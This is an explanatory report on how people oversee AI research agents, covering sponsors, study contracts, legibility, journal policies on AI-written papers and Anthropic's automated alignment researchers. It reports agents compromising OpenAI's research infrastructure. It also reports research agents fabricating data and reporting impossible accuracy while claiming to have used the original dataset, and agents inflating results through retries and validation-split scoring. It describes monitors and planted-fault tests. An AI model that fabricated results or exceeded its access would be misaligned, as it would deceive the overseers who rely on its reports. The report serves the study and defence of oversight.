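# Human oversight of AI research agents: sponsors, readable results and the final review

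## What research agents do and where people can step in

A research agent is an AI system that chooses its own next action in at least one stage of research, from the first idea to the written paper. Most current agents run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, with added software that lets the model search the literature, write code and run it. Overseeing a research agent means directing it, watching it, stopping it when necessary and checking its output before anyone relies on it.

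*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), counts a system as a research agent if it decides for itself what to do next. A chatbot that writes a piece of code each time a researcher asks for one does not count, because the researcher drives every step. A program that only generates hypotheses counts if it chooses its own next step within that stage.

Two decades ago, a "Robot Scientist" formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them and interpreted the results. It and its successors recorded each hypothesis and its origin in machine-readable form, so people could trace any claim back to its source. Newer agents take on a wider range of questions. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes several, including Sakana AI's The AI Scientist and Autoscience Institute's Carl, which has had papers accepted in blind peer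 review. Another, FutureHouse's Robin, searched the literature, identified a possible drug for a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments to test it and analysed the data.

### One study from question to use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post on how the company's researchers use agents, sorts their work into six phases that the research group Epoch AI drew up: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. For oversight, it also helps to follow the result through review and into use, because other people begin to depend on it at those stages.

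Suppose a company wants to know whether removing duplicate pages from its training data makes a small language model better at answering medical questions. Such a study would involve ordinary research choices.

A person can set the research question, choose it from an agent's list, or leave the choice to the agent. Changing direction is cheapest at this stage, before anyone has spent money on computing. At OpenAI, people still do most of this work, though less exclusively than before. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers in charge of pretraining, the first long phase of training a model, credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One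 said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Colleagues in later-stage training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

The agent next proposes a plan to train ten models, five on the full data and five on the data without duplicates, and compare their scores. It also says how it will use the medical questions. Researchers usually divide such a set into a validation split for choosing settings and a test split that they leave untouched until the end, because scores on questions that guided the choices tend to be too high. A person can approve, amend or refuse the plan. An approved plan that records the research question, data, comparisons, metrics, planned runs and permitted claims is a study contract, and a reviewer can later check the result against it.

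In March 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he lets AI do in a weekend the experimental coding that used to take him a week, but he would not yet "let it take the reins and design the whole thing" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*).

The agent then writes the training code, launches the runs, and fixes and relaunches any that crash. A person can watch the logs and pause or kill a run, but when a run lasts all night, it is easier to do nothing until the end. An interruption can also affect much more than one study. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Whether or not anyone intervenes, how much people can find out afterwards depends on the run record, which consists of the code, the logs, the list of attempts and the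 random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run so that somebody else can repeat it.

During analysis, the agent collects the scores and interprets them. How much a person has to do at this stage depends on the task. Some research tasks are outcome-gradable, meaning software can score their success automatically, as when the aim is to make a program run faster. The duplicate-pages study is only partly outcome-gradable, because a script can score the answers but cannot determine whether the model knows more medicine or has only become better at the answer format. A person can recompute the figures, ask for missing runs, or accept the numbers but reject the interpretation.

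In the write-up, the agent turns all this into a paper, and a person can go through it claim by claim and strike what the results do not support. Good prose is little guide to which claims are supported. Ding and colleagues list problems that a finished manuscript may hide: a weak baseline (the comparison that the new method has to beat), a run that nobody can reproduce, an invented citation, or one favourable result selected afterwards from many attempts.

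At the review stage, a reviewer accepts the paper, sends it back or rejects it. The reviewer could be an AI model, even the one that did the research, but its judgment may be unreliable. Ding and colleagues cite the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, who found that GPT-4, acting as its own evaluator, could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones. Human experts can be much harder to satisfy. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which people set two research questions and agents worked on them for up to six days. The experts who had originally studied those questions rejected both papers.

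The last stage is using the finding. The company might publish it, or remove duplicates from the data for its next large model. Another agent might also base its own study on the finding, perhaps within minutes and without any publication. A person can approve the use, restrict it, or withdraw the finding later, though withdrawal becomes harder as others build on it.

### Degrees of human involvement

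The same study can run under quite different arrangements. What separates them most clearly is what happens when nobody responds.

| Arrangement | When a person acts | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every step | Before each action | The agent waits |
| Supervising with the power to intervene | At any moment during the run, by choice | The agent carries on |
| Reviewing only the final result | Once, after the agent has finished | The result stays unused |
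| Full autonomy | At no required moment | The result goes into use |

Approving every step gives the most control in theory, but it ties the agent to human working hours, and a person who has to approve two hundred small edits in a day may well stop reading them. Supervision removes the waiting but depends on someone noticing the problem in time, which gets harder as the number of agents grows. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the most-used internal platform at the AI company Anthropic in August 2026. Automated monitors checked their actions, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week went to a person.

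Reviewing only the final result requires human attention once. But a mistake made in the first hour goes uncorrected until the end, when the money has been spent and the reviewer has to reconstruct what happened. Projects can combine these arrangements, for instance by requiring approval of the plan, light supervision of the run and a full review at the end.

A research process is fully autonomous if no person has to approve a result before it is used or built on. People may still choose the question or read the paper a week later, as long as the result can go into the next model without anyone's consent. If the result has to wait for a person's decision, the process is not fully autonomous, even when an agent does everything from the question to the write-up.

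### Sponsors, final review and legibility

A sponsor is a named person who checks an agent's work, vouches for it and answers for it. In the example, this might be the researcher who signs the finding about duplicate pages and has to explain herself if it turns out to be wrong. Watching the run does not by itself make someone a sponsor. An engineer on night duty may be able to stop every agent without being responsible for what any of them concludes.

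Final review is the check of a finished result before anyone publishes, uses or builds on it. The sponsor or an independent reviewer may carry it out.

Human oversight needs results that a person can check. Legibility is the degree to which a person can follow a result and tell a correct one from a similar-looking wrong one. The second part is harder to achieve, because a paper can be pleasant to read and still give its reader no way to spot an error in it. Developers can train a model to give answers that people can check more easily, but it may then get fewer answers right than a model trained only for correctness. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax.

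Output-based evaluation inspects only the result, while process-based evaluation inspects how the result came about and what produced it. Suppose the agent's final table gives 68.9% correct answers for the ordinary models and 71.4% for the models trained without duplicate pages. The agent took these scores from the validation split, after using the same questions to pick the best of forty settings for the new method. A reviewer can't see this from the table, because the gain is plausible, the columns have the right labels, and the text agrees with the numbers. A reviewer who checks the process would find the wrong file name in the evaluation script and the other thirty-nine settings in the list of attempts.

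Undark reports a study, not yet peer-reviewed at the time, in which Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues tested two research agents, The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. The researchers had added noise to a dataset, which made perfect accuracy impossible, yet The AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracy of 95% and sometimes 100%. Both agents seem at times to have made up data, analysed it, and stated in the final report that they had used the original dataset. Shah's team could recognise the scores as impossible because it had added the noise itself. A reviewer with only the paper would have had much less evidence, and Shah proposes that journals and conferences audit the logs and the code.

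People can evaluate an agent's process only where logs exist and the developers share them. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Process-based evaluation also takes longer, and an agent can follow a flawless process and still answer a question that was not worth asking. When a task can be graded by its outcome, a sound test of the output may be enough.

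### How much of the work agents do now

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026, also based on self-reported figures, says that agents finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, and still describes humans as "a core part of the AI research loop". By October, according to Infobae, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. Review capacity, the number of results that qualified people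 can check properly in a given time, does not rise just because agents produce more. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction.

Anthropic published a different measure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses an Epoch AI scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", its model Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, and had not reached AL5 in any area the company measured. The rating does not show how closely the person supervised.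 Anthropic used its own models to rate internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. On the related question of how fast AI is progressing, METR, an external organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic from the inside. It estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers cannot fully check that estimate either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

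### Three questions about oversight

Who is responsible for a result when an agent did most of the work? How much accuracy is lost, and how much extra effort is needed, to get results that a person can read and check? How does a required final review affect the speed of research and the autonomy of the agents? Human review of code has already become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If review of finished research causes similar delays, developers have a motive to make it faster, and possibly to drop it.

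## Naming a human sponsor and deciding what the sponsor answers for

A detailed proposal for making a person responsible for AI research comes from academic philosophy. In *Publishing robots*, Hadsell, Eva and Huitt (2025) argue that journals should strongly consider publishing an excellent philosophy paper written by an AI system, though they leave open whether any system can write one yet. To keep people in the process, they propose the Sponsorship Model, in which a journal considers an AI manuscript only if at least one person sponsors it.

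### How the Sponsorship Model works

Hadsell and colleagues explain the model with two imaginary logicians, Laura and Bill, who believe their field has neglected a problem. They prompt an AI system to survey and sort a large literature in an original way. They then go through the manuscript, check the citations and do whatever else they would do with a paper of their own. If they think the result is excellent, they send it to a journal, declare it as AI work and vouch for it. The editors then send it to reviewers and make a decision, as with any other submission. The byline might read "Bard via Laura and Bill", after the chatbot that Google then offered. The proposal does not settle when a person who writes skilful prompts becomes a co-author instead of a sponsor.

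Because the sponsors read the paper first, editors receive only work that somebody has checked and is willing to defend. AI systems can produce papers much faster than people, and a journal that accepted their papers without sponsors could face a nearly endless queue. Editors already have too much to read. Schuklenk, an editor of *Bioethics* for 25 years, writes in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026) that some authors now send two or three article-length manuscripts a week, on widely different topics. Good writing no longer helps an editor sort them. Anna Wexler, who edits another bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026) that AI gives articles a gloss while "the underlying argument isn't quite there".

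Sponsorship also divides the blame for a flawed paper between the sponsor and the journal. Editors already answer for what they publish. Hadsell and colleagues cite *Hypatia*, a journal of feminist philosophy, whose editorial team apologised after critics attacked an article it had published in 2017. But editors and reviewers cannot know every source that an AI system might misreport, invent or plagiarise. A sponsor takes on part of that checking. Hadsell and colleagues think the sponsor also takes on most of the responsibility, because the sponsor chose to submit the paper.

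Their remaining reason is a fear that if AI systems both wrote and reviewed philosophy, the field could drift towards terms and problems that no human philosopher cares about. With a sponsor, at least one human has to understand each paper well enough to find it worth publishing.

Some reviewers might refuse on principle to read papers written by AI systems. Hadsell and colleagues suggest that journals could deal with this by not telling reviewers that an AI system wrote the paper. That would protect the paper from prejudice, but reviewers would lose a good reason to look up every reference and would depend even more on the sponsor's check.

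### Limits on the number of sponsored papers

A careless sponsor could still submit a new paper every day. Hadsell and colleagues therefore strongly recommend a limit and list four options. A journal could cap the number of AI papers it reviews each year. Each philosopher could sponsor only one AI paper a year. Each paper could need three or more sponsors. Or anyone who sponsors a paper at a journal could lose the right to submit their own work there for a year.

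Suppose 1,000 people are eligible to sponsor papers, and each may sponsor one a year. They can submit at most 1,000 papers a year, or 333 if each paper needs three sponsors.

| Limit | Most AI papers a year from 1,000 eligible sponsors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A journal reviews 20 AI papers a year (an invented figure) | 20 at that journal | Weak papers may take the places before better ones arrive |
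| Each person sponsors one paper a year | 1,000 across all journals | Journals need a shared register to enforce it |
| Each paper needs three sponsors, and each person sponsors once a year | 333 across all journals | Each sponsor may leave the checking to the other two |
| Sponsors may not submit their own work to the same journal for a year | No fixed maximum | People who had no plans to submit there lose nothing |

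The three-sponsor rule limits the number of papers only if journals also restrict how often a person may sponsor. Otherwise, the same three people could sponsor a paper every week. The rule also doesn't save any human work. If a proper check takes ten working days and each person sponsors at most one paper a year, 1,000 sponsors spend up to 10,000 days a year on checking, whether a paper needs one sponsor or three. With three, each paper gets thirty days of checking instead of ten, provided that all three sponsors do the work.

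Many journals already consider only one submission per person at a time, and Hadsell and colleagues want to keep that policy. It is much looser than an annual limit because one person could submit four papers a year to a journal that decides within three months.

All these limits depend on honesty. A person who submits an AI paper as her own work escapes the quota, needs no co-sponsors and can submit again next month. Schuklenk considers AI-text detectors unreliable because light editing defeats them and they often mistake non-native English speakers' prose for AI text. Disclosing AI use can also harm an author's reputation, according to *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025). A strict limit on declared AI work may therefore penalize the people who declare it. Journals could avoid this by limiting each person's total submissions, whether or not AI wrote them, but that would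 also restrict prolific human authors.

### The rules that servers, journals and conferences use

arXiv, a server on which researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, has no special category for sponsored work. It holds human authors fully responsible for everything in a paper, whatever tools they used. In 2026 it introduced a one-year suspension for authors who submit AI output that they have not checked. The penalty is easiest to apply when the neglect is obvious, for example when a reference leads to a paper that does not exist. A wrong but plausible number in a results table gives a moderator nothing to act on.

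Servers have little choice about this, because their moderators cannot study every paper. In announcing an AI policy for SocArXiv, a similar server for the social sciences, Cohen (2026) says the team wanted to keep out low-quality AI material without spending too much time on each paper. The team also wanted to help independent researchers who try to meet scholarly standards but need guidance.

Schuklenk would require every manuscript to have a guarantor, an identifiable person who warrants that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they are not. Editors would not ask who or what wrote the text, because in his view they could never reliably find out, and anonymous review already treats the question as irrelevant. He notes that Drummond Rennie of the medical journal *JAMA* and colleagues argued for guarantors well before generative AI.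 A guarantor has much the same duties as a sponsor, but because every manuscript needs a guarantor, nobody gains by hiding the use of AI.

The journal *Ethics* asks for more disclosure. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reports that authors must state which AI tools they used and how. The journal also bars AI systems from authorship, makes authors take full moral and legal responsibility, and may ban those who break the rules. The policy treats some copying of AI text as plagiarism. One philosopher who commented on it was unsure where the line fell, and distinguished pasting in a chatbot's sentence from asking it to shorten his own rough paragraph.

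Editors have more reason to trust a promise from someone they know. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *A public choice analysis of the new AI policy* (2026), a reader objected that a pledge from a stranger is worth nothing, so pledges in effect screen out outsiders. Sponsorship has the same problem. If journals accept only established academics as sponsors, an unknown researcher with a sound AI-assisted result must first persuade one of them to spend time on it. Letting anyone act as a sponsor would remove that barrier, but some sponsors would then have no reputation to lose.

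Other venues give AI systems a larger role. At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference, AI systems were the lead authors and also reviewed papers, while human co-authors supervised the work. Readers could see the AI's role in the byline and still had a person to ask. aiXiv, a platform for research by AI systems and people, uses AI models as reviewers. AI reviewers can keep up with many submissions, but they cannot lose a job or a reputation over a bad decision, so someone still has to answer for the paper when the reviewers are wrong.

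### The Philosophy & Public Affairs case

In August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Goldstein compares his role to that of "a heavy-handed supervisor" who writes with a PhD student.

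Goldstein followed most of the Sponsorship Model. He checked the article, submitted it under his own name and did not deceive the editors. But the byline names only him, and the article mentions Claude in the acknowledgments at the end, so a reader could read the whole argument without knowing who had written most of it. With a byline in the style of "Bard via Laura and Bill", readers would have known from the start.

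Goldstein and the journal's editor in chief, Jason Brennan, both called the article an experiment. Later that month, after philosophers had discussed it at length online, the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the new policy, which associate editor Seth Lazar had posted on X. Under the policy, journals have at least two functions, spreading new knowledge and identifying talented researchers. The editors reason that researchers have many other ways to share knowledge but few to show talent, which roughly means the ability to do and communicate research, alone or with others. An article that Claude mostly wrote is poor evidence of that ability in the person named on it.

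This reason would apply even if Goldstein's article contained no mistakes and he answered for every word. It therefore conflicts with the Sponsorship Model over the purpose of journals. Hadsell and colleagues had tried to settle that question by imagining Bob, a philosopher who writes excellent papers in his sleep but is terrible at philosophy when awake. They think a journal should publish his papers because its main purpose is to spread excellent philosophy. If his publications then mislead a hiring committee, the committee needs a better way to judge candidates.

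The three philosophers expect that if AI papers made publication records useless, university committees would give more weight to teaching, service or papers from before the change. They concede that this could come too late for some people, such as a candidate who needs six prestigious publications for tenure and might have only five when AI papers take over the journals. Lazar's colleagues have a reasonable point here, since universities could take years to adjust and a journal can prevent some of the damage now. Their ban also conflicts less with the proposal than it seems to, because Hadsell and colleagues explicitly allow some journals to remain open only to human authors. They would have more reason to object if every journal did the same.

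The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had already given a different reason in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026). He argues that when a human expert writes a text, their authorship is evidence that the view deserves attention. The same text from a language model would come with less of this evidence. Readers similarly treat a journal's name as a sign that several experts have judged the paper worth reading.

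A sponsor can supply some of what Schwitzgebel wants. If a respected logician may sponsor only one AI paper a year, other logicians can learn a good deal from her choice. They learn less if she can sponsor one a week, or if they suspect that she skimmed the paper. Even a careful sponsor has judged an argument that somebody else constructed, and may not have considered the alternatives that an author would have tried and abandoned.

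The journal's stated reason for the ban matters little to a company that uses research agents. The company in the duplicate-pages example can assess its researchers in other ways, but it still needs somebody to answer for the result.

### Blame without understanding or control

Goldstein also had an advantage over the sponsor of an experiment, who would have to vouch for events that the paper only describes. As Hadsell and colleagues point out, a philosophy article is supposed to contain the proof of its own claims, so a competent reader can judge the argument from the text. They use this to answer the objection that AI systems are unreliable authors, since even a bad philosopher may produce one excellent paper, and readers can see that it is excellent.

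That creates a risk for which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, a person close to an automated system but with little control over it absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who suddenly had to take over and had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude because the automation usually did it.

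A research sponsor could end up in the same position. Suppose the researcher who must sign the duplicate-pages study receives the finished paper on Thursday and has to decide by Friday whether to sign it. She looks up the references, recalculates the averages and finds nothing wrong, but she doesn't have permission to open the agent's logs. Months later, a colleague discovers that the scores came from the validation split. Her signature makes her the obvious person to blame, but she had no way of finding the mistake.

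Defenders of sponsorship reply that people check more carefully when they have something to lose. Hadsell and colleagues start from the idea that praise and censure give authors a reason to produce good work, and use sponsors to preserve that incentive for AI papers. The reply is strongest for errors that are quick to find. A sponsor can look up a suspicious citation in a few minutes, so even a modest penalty should be enough to make her do it.

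But the sponsor has less reason to check when she cannot see the evidence, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one result in five contains a serious error, half of these errors later come to light, and the sponsor regards the damage to her career from each exposed error as equivalent to losing 100 working days. If she signs without checking, her expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100, or 10 days. A check that catches 80% of errors would therefore be worth up to eight days of her time. With access only to the finished paper, she might catch 10% of errors, and checking would be worth no more than one day.

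If the penalty doubles, the sponsor with good access has reason to spend up to 16 days on the check, leaving an expected loss of four days. The sponsor who has only the paper has reason to spend at most two days, leaving an expected loss of 18 days. The harsher penalty makes the first sponsor much more careful, but for the second it mostly adds blame for errors she would have missed anyway. Her sensible response is to stop sponsoring papers, if her employer lets her.

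So the reply succeeds only where the sponsor can find the errors and can decline to sign. The reason for the penalty also matters. arXiv suspends authors for failing to check AI output, which they could have done. A rule that punished every sponsor whose result turned out to be wrong would also punish people who had checked it as well as anyone could. When a careful sponsor misses an error, a correction or retraction repairs the record without treating the sponsor as negligent.

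Hadsell and colleagues also argue that publishing does not strictly require accountability, since some journals publish anonymous or pseudonymous work and no editor would withdraw an accepted paper because its author had died in an accident. These examples support the argument less than they seem to, because the author who died expected to answer for the paper while writing it and presumably took care for that reason. An AI system never has a career to protect, so the incentive to be careful has to come from the people around it.

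### What a sponsor inside a company needs

Journal sponsors volunteer, but an employee may become a sponsor because a manager puts her name on a form. The argument for holding a sponsor mainly responsible rests on her own choice to submit the paper, so it is weaker in this case. If the manager who assigned her also set a deadline that made a check impossible, the manager should share responsibility for that check.

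The time a sponsor needs depends on how closely she follows the work. In *Vibe physics*, a guest post on Anthropic's website, physics professor Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes supervising Claude through a calculation in theoretical physics. He gave all his instructions as text and never touched a file himself. The paper took two weeks instead of the usual year, but it required an expert's attention throughout and went through more than 110 drafts, or about eight a day. At that pace, a person who did nothing else could see about 26 such papers through in a year. One project by an unusually qualified supervisor can't establish a general rate, but it suggests that a sponsor cannot follow dozens of projects this closely at once.

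A company can therefore limit sponsorship by hours. If a researcher has ten hours a week for checking and a typical result needs five, she can sponsor two a week. If agents produce a third, it waits or goes to somebody else. An annual limit like the one for journals would make little sense for a team that needs several small results every week. But a sponsor with no limit will soon be signing things she has not read.

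The sponsor also needs expertise in the subject of the study. An engineer who knows the training software well might confirm that every run finished but miss that the medical questions reward a particular answer format. If no one person knows enough, two sponsors can divide the work, as long as each signs for a stated part. This avoids the weakness of the three-sponsor rule, under which everyone vouches for everything and may assume the others have read the difficult pages.

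A sponsor needs access to the records before she signs. For an experiment, she needs the study contract and the whole run record, including the failed attempts. She also needs permission to rerun part of the work, since she may be unable to confirm a doubtful score if she can read the evaluation script but not run it. If the company withholds some records for security reasons, she can say so in her statement and leave the claims that depend on them to someone with access.

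A precise statement protects her better than a general promise that the paper is sound. For the duplicate-pages study, she might confirm that:

- the scores in the paper match the logs and come from the test split;
- the agent trained the ten models in the study contract, and the paper reports any additional runs;
- the cited papers exist and support the claims attached to them;
- the conclusion covers only the model size and the medical questions in the study.

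Other people would answer for the rest. The engineers who run the logging system can better guarantee that no agent altered the logs. The executive who decides to remove duplicate pages from the data for the company's next large model answers for that decision, including the choice to rely on a study of a small model. This division resembles the one between sponsors and editors, but a company has to write it down beforehand because everyone has a reason to remember it differently after a failure.

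Finally, the sponsor needs the power to refuse. If she does not sign, the result should stay unused, even if that delays the next training run. Her manager should not be able to bypass her by quietly asking a more agreeable colleague to sign. A second sponsor may reasonably disagree with her, but should see her written objection first, and the objection should stay with the result. She also needs to know that refusing will not harm her pay or chances of promotion. Otherwise she has to weigh a definite loss now against the possibility that somebody finds an error later.

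These conditions are expensive to meet, and some critics doubt that a human signature adds much to good automated checks. But a company that names a sponsor for every result without meeting the conditions will know whom to blame for errors and will have done little to prevent them.

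## Setting the study and supervising the run

A sponsor can refuse a result more easily if she specified in advance what the agent had to do. The instruction "Find out whether removing duplicate pages helps" leaves the agent free to choose the medical questions, the number of models and how to treat runs that crash. Even if all these choices were sensible, the agent could make some of them after seeing the scores, and a chance result could then be mistaken for a finding.

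In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026), computer scientists at Imperial College London, propose that a person approve a study contract before the agent starts. Software would then compare what the agent ran with what the person approved. The proposal covers only computational research, where code, seeds and scores leave records. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

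### What the sponsor approves

The contract has eight parts. The right-hand column shows how a sponsor might fill them in for the duplicate-pages study.

| Part of the contract | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and scope of the claims | Does removing duplicates improve this small model's medical answers? No claims about larger models |
| Data | The exact version of the training data, and the validation and test splits |
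| Arms (the things to compare) | Full data against data without duplicates, with equal training time |
| Metrics and decision rules | Share of correct answers on the test split, and the smallest gain that counts as an improvement |
| Expected runs | Ten, five for each arm, with their seeds |
| Required evidence | A log, a settings file and a score file for every run |
| Authority and approval | Who approved which version |
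| Adaptation policy | What the agent may change without asking |

The evidence limits the claims a study can support. In an example from Waks and Glocker, a study without data from an outside site can still support a claim about a benchmark, but the software should block a claim about several sites.

An agent may draft the contract and propose changes to it, but only a person can approve it, through a login that the agent cannot use. A "yes" typed into the chat with the agent does not count as approval. After approval, the software computes a digest, a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the contract file.

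A digest is of little use if the agent just copies it into the report, because the agent could still have run something else. Waks and Glocker therefore want a chain of digests that links the approved plan to the program that turns it into instructions, to the instructions themselves and to the recorded observations. Matching digests show that nobody altered the files along the way, but not that the observations were true when the system recorded them, so the logs must reach the checker by a route that the agent cannot rewrite. Agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026, so a sponsor can't assume that the logs are protected in this way.

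### What the agent may change alone

Researchers often change their plans for good reasons, and an agent that had to follow a fixed list of steps would waste money on experiments that early results had already made pointless. Waks and Glocker therefore argue that the contract should freeze the rules for adapting and leave the actual path open. The adaptation policy lists the decisions the agent may take in response to its findings, the range of settings it may search, the conditions for stopping, and the circumstances in which it may add or drop runs.

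The agent can normally move files, switch to another machine or use more parallel workers without approval, because these are usually engineering changes. Changes to the arms, the metrics or the decision rules usually alter the science and need fresh approval. A few changes could count as either engineering or science. Changing the batch size (the number of examples a model processes before each update) is one, because it can affect how the model learns. The sponsor therefore has to decide in the contract whether the agent may change it.

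In the duplicate-pages study, she might let the agent try up to forty settings on the validation split, as long as both arms get the same forty. She might also let it restart a crashed run up to twice with the same seed. It would have to ask before adding a sixth seed, cleaning the data in a new way or replacing the medical questions.

If the agent finds something interesting outside these limits, it can request an amendment and wait for a person to respond, or it can pursue the lead as a separate exploratory study that supports weaker claims. A narrow policy will bring the sponsor many requests, some of them at night, while a very broad one leaves the agent to decide almost everything after it has seen the data.

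Little of this exists as working software yet. The prototype can admit runs and handle retries under the policy. Waks and Glocker have specified rules for stopping runs early but have not implemented them. In an audit, the prototype refused 11 of 14 unauthorised actions, but the audit did not test the other three.

### Runs that never finish

Some planned runs will crash or run out of time. Waks and Glocker give the example of a study with 24 planned runs, of which 20 finish. Suppose 15 of those reach the target score. The success rate is 75% (15 of 20) if the agent counts only the finished runs, and 62.5% (15 of 24) if it counts the unfinished runs as failures.

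Either figure could be the right one. If four runs crashed because the new method made training unstable, leaving them out hides that weakness. If a power cut stopped them, counting them as failures penalizes the method for an unrelated problem, and it would be better to repeat them with the same seeds. The sponsor has to fix the rule for missing data in advance, because afterwards everyone knows which rule gives the more favorable result. Whatever the rule is, the record must account for all 24 runs.

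When an agent retries a crashed run, the retry is still part of the same planned run, and the record should show both attempts. Otherwise the agent can raise its reported success rate by trying again. If each attempt has a 50% chance of reaching the target, an agent that makes three attempts and reports the best has an 87.5% chance of reporting a success.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. A system that restarts failed jobs and averages whatever finishes will do it by default, and a reviewer who sees only 20 consistent results may find nothing wrong with them.

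### A test with planted faults

Waks and Glocker prepared eight pairs of study packages to see which faults are visible without the contract. Each pair had a clean version and one with a planted fault. A rule-based checker that had the approved contract caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms on the clean versions. Eighteen AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged the same packages one at a time, without the contract. They flagged 104 of the 144 faulty cases, and their success depended heavily on the type of fault.

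| Planted fault | Judges that flagged it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| The executed setup does not match the approved one | 18 |
| The compared methods got unequal seeds, training or stopping rules | 17 |
| A claim about the outside world rests only on internal data | 17 |
| The package for rebuilding the study is incomplete | 17 |
| The work that ran differs from the approved work | 16 |
| A file does not match its recorded digest | 16 |
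| The description of how the data was split is missing | 2 |
| A required file of scores is missing | 1 |

The judges did well when two things in the package contradicted each other. Some packages still contained digests from the approval, which made a mismatch easy to see. When the fault was an omission, the judges had nothing to compare the package with.

However, the AI judges approved none of the faulty packages. The prompt told them to abstain if they lacked information, and in the 40 faulty cases they didn't flag, they abstained 32 times and returned no usable answer eight times. They also abstained on 63 of the 144 clean packages, approving 74 and wrongly flagging one. A sponsor who uses AI judges could treat an abstention as a request for the contract.

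The test does not establish that rule-based checkers are better than AI judges. The checker had the contract and the specific rule for the fault in question, while the judges had to look for any defect. Waks and Glocker made the packages, the faults and the labels themselves, and the 288 judgments are repeated readings of only eight pairs. They propose a fair comparison that would give the checker and the judges the same information, but they have not run it.

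The theoretical argument does not depend on these numbers. Suppose one contract requires a score for every individual medical question and another makes those scores optional. If an agent submits the same package under both, without the individual scores, the package breaks the first contract and satisfies the second. A reviewer who sees only the package, however expert, cannot tell which contract applies.

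An agent can also follow a contract exactly and still reach a false conclusion if the sponsor approved a poor test. If developers reward agents for claims that pass the check, the agents may learn to propose narrow studies that easily pass. Waks and Glocker acknowledge this risk. Nobody has yet measured whether contracts lead to more useful research.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

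The choice of metric matters even more when agents spend days trying to improve their score on it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, describes nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that worked in parallel on a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but the agents shared findings on a forum and exchanged code.

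The problem was how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can label the training examples. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher had about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the strong student had about four billion. In the main task, the student judged which of two chatbot replies was better.

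The agents tried to raise a score called the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the best accuracy. For example, if the teacher's accuracy were 60% and the best accuracy were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would correspond to 64.6% accuracy and a PGR of 0.97 to 79.4%.

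Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 agent-hours. Their work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

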